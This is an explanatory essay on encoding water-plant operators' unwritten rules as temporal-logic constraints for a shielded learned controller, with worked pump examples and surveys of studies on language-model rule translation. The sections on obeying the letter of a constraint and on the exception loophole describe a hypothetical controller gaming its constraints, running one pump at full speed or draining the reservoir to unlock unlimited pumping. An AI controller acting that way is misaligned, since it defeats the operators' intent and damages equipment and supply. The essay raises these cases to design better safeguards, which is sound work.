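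The most informative figure would be the share of limits that operators stayed within but never stated. If that share was large after the open question and small after the interview, operators mainly need better questions. If operators could pick the more dangerous situation but not say why, the engineer could still use their choices to locate the limit. If they avoided a hazard but couldn't identify it in any form, only their behaviour or a study of the plant would reveal it. The researchers could also put each operator's stated limits into a shield around a learned controller and measure how much damage the controller still did, which would be the equivalent of giving Stanley's instructions to newcomers.

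Such a study would be expensive but realistic. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe a project in which 102 anaesthetists worked through realistic simulated emergencies and gave interviews about their decisions.

A few weeks in a simulator can't reproduce 30 years with one machine, so a smaller study on real equipment would also be useful. Engineers could measure the vibration of a plant's older pumps across their full range of speeds. Without sharing the results, they could then ask the operators which speeds to avoid on each pump and compare the answers with the measurements.

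## Which operator rules should bind a learned controller, and how to write them

An operator may describe a rule accurately and still follow it for a reason that doesn't apply to a machine. The four views differ on whether such a rule should bind the controller. Specialists in knowledge elicitation tend to trust it if several experienced operators have explained it and corrected the draft. Inverse constraint learning would make it a limit regardless of the reason, because the method uses only what operators avoid. Process-safety engineers would wait for evidence from the plant. Researchers in interactive machine learning would leave it out until an operator objected to something the controller did. The choice is easier once the engineer knows why the operator follows the rule.

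### Four reasons behind operators' rules

An operator's rule may express a physical limit, a margin for human reaction time, a habit, or a workaround for a fault or a bad procedure. Suppose an operator at the waterworks from the earlier examples says, "I keep the well above two metres." The pump may draw in air as soon as the water falls below that level. Or it may draw in air only at 1.25 metres, and she may keep the extra 0.75 metres because the level can fall that far in the time she takes to notice a blocked screen and slow the pump. Two metres may be a round number she learned from whoever trained her. Or the level sensor may stick below two metres, so nobody trusts a lower reading.

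| Reason for the rule | A question that helps to identify it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | What would break, and how do we know? | Hard constraint, with a threshold from calculations, ratings or tests |
| Margin for human reaction time | Would you need it if you could act within a second? | Hard constraint, with the margin recalculated |
| Habit | What happened on shifts that did it differently? | None, or a soft constraint for a trial period |
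| Workaround | What would someone have to fix before you could stop doing this? | Temporary hard constraint until someone fixes the cause |

A physical limit should be a hard constraint when crossing it once could wreck equipment or hurt someone. When crossing it only causes gradual wear, a few minutes above the limit may do very little damage. Engineers can then allow a fixed number of minutes above the limit each year, or set a penalty if they can estimate the repair bill.

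The margin for reaction time depends on who or what has to react. In the earlier calculation, a shield that acts immediately needed a margin of only 0.3 metres, so the limit could fall from 2 metres to 1.55. But if the controller fails and an operator has to take over, she needs the full 0.75 metres. Engineers should therefore reduce the margin only if an automatic backup, such as an interlock that slows the pump, would take over instead.

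Habits should usually stay out of the shield, since a controller that has to keep all of them can't improve on the operators. But a rule whose reason everyone has forgotten looks like a habit. The microgrid study, for example, dropped the rule that one generator must always run, though that rule may have protected voltage and frequency. An engineer can start with a soft constraint and remove it once supervised operation without the habit has caused no trouble. To set the penalty, the engineer can ask what saving would justify abandoning the habit. If the manager would do so to save €20 a day but not €2, the penalty should lie between those figures.

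Workarounds need a hard constraint while the fault lasts, because a temporary fault still creates a real danger. Operators may be least willing to mention these rules, since some of them break a written procedure.

### When operators depart from written procedures

Peres, Smith and Sasangohar interviewed workers in the process industries for *Worker-centered investigation of issues with procedural systems*. They write that problems with procedures have contributed to incidents in many high-risk industries. They also point out that much earlier research sampled only companies already trying to improve safety through better procedures, which may have made the problem look smaller than it was.

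Hendricks, Kannan and Ahmed (2019) surveyed 174 people, mainly in oil, gas and chemicals, about departures from procedures, attitudes to the process for changing procedures, and opinions of procedure quality. Workers' opinions of quality were the central variable in all the analyses. This suggests engineers should check the procedure before they blame the operator for departing from it, although a survey of opinions can't show that poor procedures cause departures.

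An American Petroleum Institute guide, cited in an article in PTQ (2026), a refinery trade magazine, warns that workers will create unofficial procedures once the written ones are out of date, and that the unofficial ones may not deal adequately with safety. The article also cites the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, which attributed 29 per cent of procedural failures to people not following the procedure. The article, by a vendor's consultant, argues that in many of these cases operators were responding sensibly to an unreliable document. That is plausible, but the 29 per cent figure doesn't show how often that was the reason.

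Both the written procedure and the operators' version can therefore be wrong. A shield copied from the manual may enforce an instruction that operators abandoned for a good reason, and one copied from operators' practice may preserve a workaround for a valve replaced years ago. An international survey of operators also found that departures from procedure were correlated with incidents and near misses, so the operators' version isn't necessarily safer. Before turning either version into a constraint, the engineer should list every point where the control traces differ from the procedure and ask why.

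Disagreement between operators can help identify the reason for a rule. If two shifts do opposite things and have had equally little trouble, each is probably following a habit. If everyone agrees that a tank can get too hot but they give limits of 78, 80 and 85 °C, there is probably a real limit and they are leaving different margins below it. The engineer should look for that physical limit rather than average the answers, because nobody has evidence for the average of 81 °C.

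A vote is even less useful when only one operator follows the rule. The rule may be an odd habit, or that operator may be the only one who was on shift when the intake pipe froze. The engineer should find out which before discarding the rule.

### Cues that no instrument records

Some rules are clear but use information that the controller doesn't have. A weather forecaster may judge fog by counting how many floors of a tall building are visible from the window, but no sensor supplies that count. If the forecaster can see seven floors and each is about 3.5 metres high, the base of the fog is roughly 25 metres above the ground. An instrument that measures the height of the cloud base could replace the count if tests showed that the two agreed. A camera could also count the floors, or the forecaster could type in the number.

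A plant has similar options for the sound of a pump or the colour of a river. If operators enter the observation by hand, it needs an expiry time, because a river recorded as "brown" at eight in the morning may have cleared by noon. The engineer also has to decide what the controller may do without a recent observation. If the observation is used to detect a dangerous condition, the controller should assume the condition is present or return control to the operators.

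Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth warn in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* that even a correct rule may have no effect, or the wrong one, if its terms don't correspond to anything the controller can observe. A shield that checks a variable called "river brown" will never act if nobody sets that variable.

For rules that are hard to express as a formula, some researchers have used a language model to score a controller's decisions. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to set the output and voltage of generators on simulated grids. At intervals during training, the language model scored the controller's latest decision against operating rules written in plain language, and the program added this score to the ordinary reward. When a score looked doubtful, an expert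 could correct it or change the scoring instructions.

On a network with 30 nodes, the controller broke 7.4 per cent of its limits on average without the language model, 4.3 per cent with it, and 2.5 per cent when experts also corrected the scores. The version with expert corrections cost about 10 per cent more to run than the one with the language model alone. On a 118-node network, the rate fell less, from 9.6 per cent to 9.3 and then to 8.3.

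These figures measure breaches of written limits on lines, voltages and generators. They don't show whether the controller followed the hard-to-quantify rules that were the reason for using a language model. Because the scores affect only the training reward, the method creates soft constraints, so it is better suited to preferences about how to run the grid than to safety limits.

### From "brown" to a rule that a program can check

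The following example and its numbers are illustrative. At a waterworks, two pumps send river water through filters to a reservoir that supplies a town. An operator says: "I don't run the second pump when the river is brown." A program can't check that sentence until someone fills in what she left out:

| Missing part | What the engineer asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | What makes it brown? | Turbidity, the cloudiness caused by suspended particles |
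| Threshold | Was it brown enough on these days? | Above 50 units |
| Duration | Would you stop the pump for a brief spike? | Only after 15 minutes |
| Exception | When would you run it anyway? | When the reservoir is below 1.5 metres |
| Reason | What happens if you run both? | Too much muddy water clogs the filters |

The first question matters because peat can also turn a river brown, but it adds few particles, so a turbidity meter might give a low reading. If the operator had been worried about peat, a turbidity limit would protect the plant on the wrong days.

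The operator probably can't give a threshold of 50 units from memory, so the engineer can ask operators to note, over a few weeks, when they think the river is brown, and then compare their notes with the meter readings. The 15-minute requirement prevents an air bubble or a leaf in front of the meter from stopping a pump.

The completed rule allows the controller to run at most one pump when turbidity has been above 50 units for 15 minutes, unless the reservoir is below 1.5 metres.

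### The rule in temporal logic

Ordinary logic combines statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Temporal logic adds symbols for when the statements must be true. Signal temporal logic is a version for measured quantities and clock time, so it suits plants. With time in minutes, the pump rule becomes:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big[\big(\mathbf{H}_{[0,15]}(q>50)\ \wedge\ h\ge 1.5\big)\ \rightarrow\ n\le 1\Big]$$

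| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}$ | "Globally": the statement in brackets must be true at every moment |
| $\mathbf{H}_{[0,15]}$ | "Historically": true at every moment from 15 minutes ago until now |
| $q$ | Turbidity |
| $\wedge$ | And |
| $h$ | Water level in the reservoir, in metres |
| $\rightarrow$ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
| $n$ | Number of pumps running |

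Two other common symbols are $\mathbf{F}$, "eventually", which requires something to be true at least once in a period, and $\mathbf{U}$, "until", which requires one thing to stay true until another becomes true. Many versions of the logic cover only the present and future. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes $\mathbf{H}$ as an extension. $\mathbf{H}$ is convenient for a shield because the shield can check it against a record of the last 15 minutes.

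If turbidity rises above 50 units at 10:00 and stays there, the second pump must be off from 10:15. Writing the rule as a formula also makes it easier to find cases that the original sentence left unclear. For example, if turbidity drops to 49 for one minute at 10:20, the 15 minutes start again, so the controller could run the second pump until 10:36. An operator would probably leave it off. If so, the rule needs a separate condition for ending the restriction, such as an hour below 40.

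The exception has a similar problem. As written, the second pump may start when the reservoir is at 1.49 metres but must stop at 1.50, so it could switch on and off all night. The operator may have meant that once the pump has started, it can run until the reservoir reaches two metres. "Unless" fits both meanings, so the engineer has to ask the operator which one was intended.

### Replaying the rule on old logs

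Before enforcing the rule, the engineer can test whether operators have followed it. Suppose the logs contain 200 muddy hours, when turbidity had been above 50 for at least 15 minutes. The second pump ran in 14 of them, and in 11 of those the reservoir was below 1.5 metres, so the exception applied. The engineer can then ask the operators about the other three hours.

If they explain that the turbidity meter was dirty, that calls for a check on the meter. If a technician was testing the pump, that calls for a maintenance mode, and if the fire brigade needed water, that calls for another exception. If someone made a mistake, the rule needs no change. Operators will soon stop explaining their workarounds if managers use such replays to discipline people.

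The 186 hours without the second pump are weaker evidence than they seem, because demand may have been too low to need it. The engineer should compare them with hours when the river was clear and demand and the reservoir level were similar. If the second pump ran in 90 of 200 such hours, operators were clearly avoiding it when the river was muddy. If it ran in only 15, the logs hardly support the rule.

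A replay also shows how much the result depends on the threshold. If a threshold of 40 units would flag another 30 muddy hours when both pumps ran without filter trouble, 40 is probably too strict. But the logs can't show what would happen under a controller that runs the plant differently.

### Obeying the letter of a constraint

For years the pumps ran at a fixed speed and each delivered about 100 litres a second, so counting pumps was a good way to control the flow. Suppose the pumps now have variable-speed motors, and the filters clog early if they receive more than 110 litres a second of muddy water.

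| Operation in muddy water | Flow in litres a second | Pump rule | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump at its usual speed | 100 | Obeyed | Safe |
| One pump at full speed | 140 | Obeyed | Clog early |
| Two pumps at half flow | 100 | Broken | Safe |

A learned controller whose reward depends on the water delivered may well choose the second row. That would break no constraint but would do the damage the operator was trying to prevent. The rule would also stop the controller from running two pumps slowly, which is harmless and may use less electricity.

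The limit therefore belongs on the flow through the filters. If $Q$ is that flow in litres a second, the engineer can replace $n\le1$ with $Q\le110$:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big[\big(\mathbf{H}_{[0,15]}(q>50)\ \wedge\ h\ge 1.5\big)\ \rightarrow\ Q\le 110\Big]$$

Even this limit is right only while all four filters are working. At 110 litres a second, each filter takes 27.5. If the staff take one out for cleaning, the other three have to take nearly 37 each. A limit of 27.5 litres a second on each working filter would cover both cases. The engineer could make this correction because the operator had explained the rule, and would have had no cause to look at the filters if the record had contained only "one pump".

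The exception creates another loophole, because the controller can influence the reservoir level. If electricity is cheap at night, the controller might let the reservoir fall to 1.49 metres by the evening, so that the exception allows it to pump muddy water without limit at the cheap rate. No operator would treat a low reservoir as permission to do this. The engineer could require an operator to confirm each use of the exception, or penalise every minute below 1.5 metres.

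One way to find loopholes is to train a controller under the draft constraint in a simulator that includes clogging, then check how it earns its reward.

### Checking that all the constraints can be met

Constraints that are sensible individually can be impossible to meet together. Suppose another operator wants at least 120 litres a second through the pipes on freezing nights, to keep them from icing up. If the river is also muddy that night, the limit of 110 litres a second applies too, and no flow satisfies both rules. A program called a constraint solver can search for such conflicts before the controller encounters one.

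Other conflicts develop over time. Suppose the town uses 150 litres a second and the reservoir covers 1,200 square metres. The reservoir must never fall below 1 metre, and more than 140 litres a second would wash material out of the filters, so that limit applies even in an emergency. When a flood makes the river muddy, the reservoir starts at 3 metres:

- At 110 litres a second, the reservoir loses 40 litres a second, or 0.12 metres an hour. It reaches 1.5 metres after 12.5 hours.
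- The exception then allows 140 litres a second. The reservoir still loses 10 litres a second, or 0.03 metres an hour, and reaches 1 metre after another 16.7 hours.

If the reservoir starts at 3 metres, the controller can meet every constraint for about 29 hours of muddy water, after which it must break one whatever it does. If it starts at 2 metres, that time falls to about 21 hours. If the longest flood on record lasted 24 hours, the reservoir must start at about 2.4 metres or more. The check has therefore produced a constraint that no operator mentioned, which is to keep at least that much water in the reservoir whenever a flood could begin.

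A computer can do the same calculation for many states at once. It starts with $S_0$, the set of states that satisfy every state limit, and repeatedly removes the states from which the controller could be forced out:

$$S_{k+1}=\{\,s\in S_k:\ \text{some } a\in\mathcal{A}(s)\ \text{gives}\ f(s,a,w)\in S_k\ \text{for every } w\,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of actions that satisfy every action limit in state $s$, $w$ is the conditions the controller can't control, such as demand and turbidity, and $f$ gives the next state. Once a round removes no states, the controller can obey every constraint indefinitely from any remaining state, as long as the model is right and includes conditions at least as bad as the real ones. From the removed states, the controller may be unable to avoid breaking a constraint. If no states remain, or if the remaining states exclude normal operation, the list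 of constraints needs to change.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that can change its own specification when the assumptions behind it fail. The specification is written in a form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the surroundings, such as "no flood lasts more than 24 hours", from what the controller guarantees. The repair program revises the specification so that a shield can satisfy it again, and explains in readable form which assumptions or guarantees it weakened. That explanation would be useful at a waterworks, but people should decide in advance whether to weaken the guarantee for the filters or the one for the town's supply, because the choice affects who bears the harm.

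### Translating plain-language rules with language models

Few plant engineers know temporal logic, so researchers have asked language models to write the formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each, or 450 formulas in all. Depending on the model, 63 to 83 per cent of the formulas were right. Linear temporal logic is a simpler form of temporal logic that can express the order of events but not the number of minutes between them.

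The hardest requirement was short and resembled the pump rule. It allowed operators to override a system manually except under two conditions, and only 17 per cent of the formulas for it were right. A typical wrong formula allowed the override when neither condition applied but left out what must happen when one did. The equivalent for the pumps would be "if the water is clear or the reservoir is low, the second pump may run", which places no limit on the pumps in muddy water. Across all the requirements, the most common fault was leaving out part of the original sentence.

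Comparing a model's answers to repeated requests isn't a dependable way to check them. The most accurate model, GPT 5.2, was also the least consistent, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different words. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also give consistent but wrong answers.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to translate 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems into formulas. GPT-4o alone translated 43.8 per cent correctly. It identified 98.5 per cent of the basic statements, such as "GPS signal is restored", but often combined them wrongly, and it translated "unless" as "not" when the requirement meant "until". Accuracy rose to 88.4 per cent when the model instead sorted each requirement into a tree of conditions and time relations, and fixed rules turned the tree into a formula.

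Engineers could view and edit the tree as a diagram, and they corrected all 13 remaining errors within 10 minutes. One requirement had called for an action "as soon as possible", which the model translated as "eventually". The test left out requirements with explicit times, such as a response within five seconds, because linear temporal logic can't express them. It would therefore have left out the 15-minute pump rule.

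Ye and colleagues' program passes time and unit calculations to ordinary software, which converts "half an hour" to 1,800 seconds or 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres, so the language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. They also distinguish being above a threshold from crossing it. If a program translated "when turbidity rises above 50" as a crossing, the limit on the pumps would apply only at the moment turbidity passed 50.

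*Spec2Control* (2025) comes closest to process plants. GPT-5 converted written descriptions of ten plants, including a refinery, a desalination intake and a steelworks, into control diagrams. It transferred 168 of 173 alarm settings correctly and missed or invented a value in the other five. Human review of a typical section of a plant would take an estimated 43 minutes. The descriptions already contained most of what the model needed, but in trials on commercial projects, the researchers still had to interview experienced control engineers about good practice.

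### What operators can check for themselves

The best results so far come from translating each formula back into plain language for the user to check. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a program that does this and asks for corrections. In one example, a user wanted a projector room's blind to stay closed for five minutes. The first formula used $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some point"), so the program's restatement was that the blind would be closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The user objected, and the program changed $\mathbf{F}$ to $\mathbf{G}$ ("at all times").

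In a test on 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes, the four strongest language models wrote the correct formula 81 to 89 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 98 to 99 per cent after corrections. Another language model played the user and gave the feedback. When the feedback didn't explain why a formula was wrong, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for the two strong models tested this way. One of the four strongest models is small enough for a plant to run on its own computers.

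Experts later examined 634 formulas that the system had accepted and found five wrong. That is a low rate for one formula but not for a whole list. The cooling project described earlier had 83 constraints. If each had the same independent chance of error, the probability of at least one wrong formula would be:

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{5}{634}\right)^{83}\approx 0.48$$

In a separate trial, real users tried the system on 40 requirements with each of seven models. With the four strongest models, they accepted a formula for 92.5 to 100 per cent of the requirements, usually after one correction or none. They accepted formulas whose restatements looked right to them, but they could still have overlooked a missing exception.

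An earlier experiment suggests that people are much worse at judging what a set of constraints will achieve. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether particular constraints would guarantee that one team won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. They tended to approve constraints that could let the team lose. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better but were also overconfident. Replacing the logical symbols with English words made no significant difference.

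The two studies seem to conflict because they set different tasks. Ye and Yin asked whether a sentence matched what the user meant, whereas Siu and colleagues asked people to imagine everything a player could do without breaking the rules. An operator can probably confirm that she meant "at most one pump", but she is much less likely to foresee that a controller could run that pump at full speed. Reading the constraint back to her is therefore a good check on the translation, but the engineer also needs replays and simulated examples to show her its consequences.

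Khandelwal and colleagues propose keeping the specification in a form that people can edit directly. It would separate hard constraints, soft preferences and rules about when an action applies, and record the source of each change. The controller would consult it at every decision, so a new hard constraint would take effect at the next step without retraining. The controller might perform poorly for a while because it hadn't been trained under the new constraint. No experiments support the proposal yet. Approving edits would also become more important, since a misplaced decimal point would take effect as quickly as a correct change.

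### Approving, dating and retiring constraints

The operators who supplied a rule should confirm its meaning and explain the exceptions in the replay. The engineer responsible for the equipment, who can judge the evidence for the threshold, should approve the rule as a hard constraint. Operators shouldn't have to approve it, because they can't vouch for the strength of a filter and shouldn't take the blame if it fails. Someone other than the author of the formula should test it. The plant manager should decide on any constraint that trades one harm against another, as the 1.5-metre exception trades clogged filters against the town's supply.

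Operators also need a way to act before this process is finished. Anyone on shift should be able to add a temporary restriction if the software first checks it against the other constraints. The restriction should then go to the responsible engineer within days. Loosening a hard constraint should always need that engineer's approval, even at night, because a tired operator with an alarm sounding has a strong reason to remove it.

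Each constraint needs a short record:

| Entry | Pump example |
|---|---|
| Operator's words | "I don't run the second pump when the river is brown" |
| Reason | Muddy water clogs the filters |
| Kind of rule | Physical limit, with an exception to protect supply |
| Evidence | Filter tests; replay of 200 muddy hours |
| People | Operators who confirmed it; engineer who approved it |
| Dates | Approval, last review and next review |
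| Earlier review if | Someone changes the filters, pumps, turbidity meter or reservoir |

In the US, employers whose plants hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. The PTQ article reports that industry standards also expect documented evidence that procedures are current, complete and followed. A yearly review is a sensible starting point for a learned controller's constraints too, but a new pump should trigger one immediately.

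A hard constraint should stay in force after its review date passes, with a reminder that goes to a more senior person each week. For example, a workaround for a sticking valve is still needed if its review date passes while the engineer is on holiday. A soft constraint based on habit can lapse on its date, since the worst result is usually a small loss of efficiency.

To retire a hard constraint, the engineer should show that the reason for it no longer applies, ask the operators whether it protects anything else, and repeat the check on the remaining list. The controller should then approach the old limit gradually while someone watches. The record should stay on file, because an engineer who hears about the brown river from a retired operator ten years later may otherwise put the old rule back.
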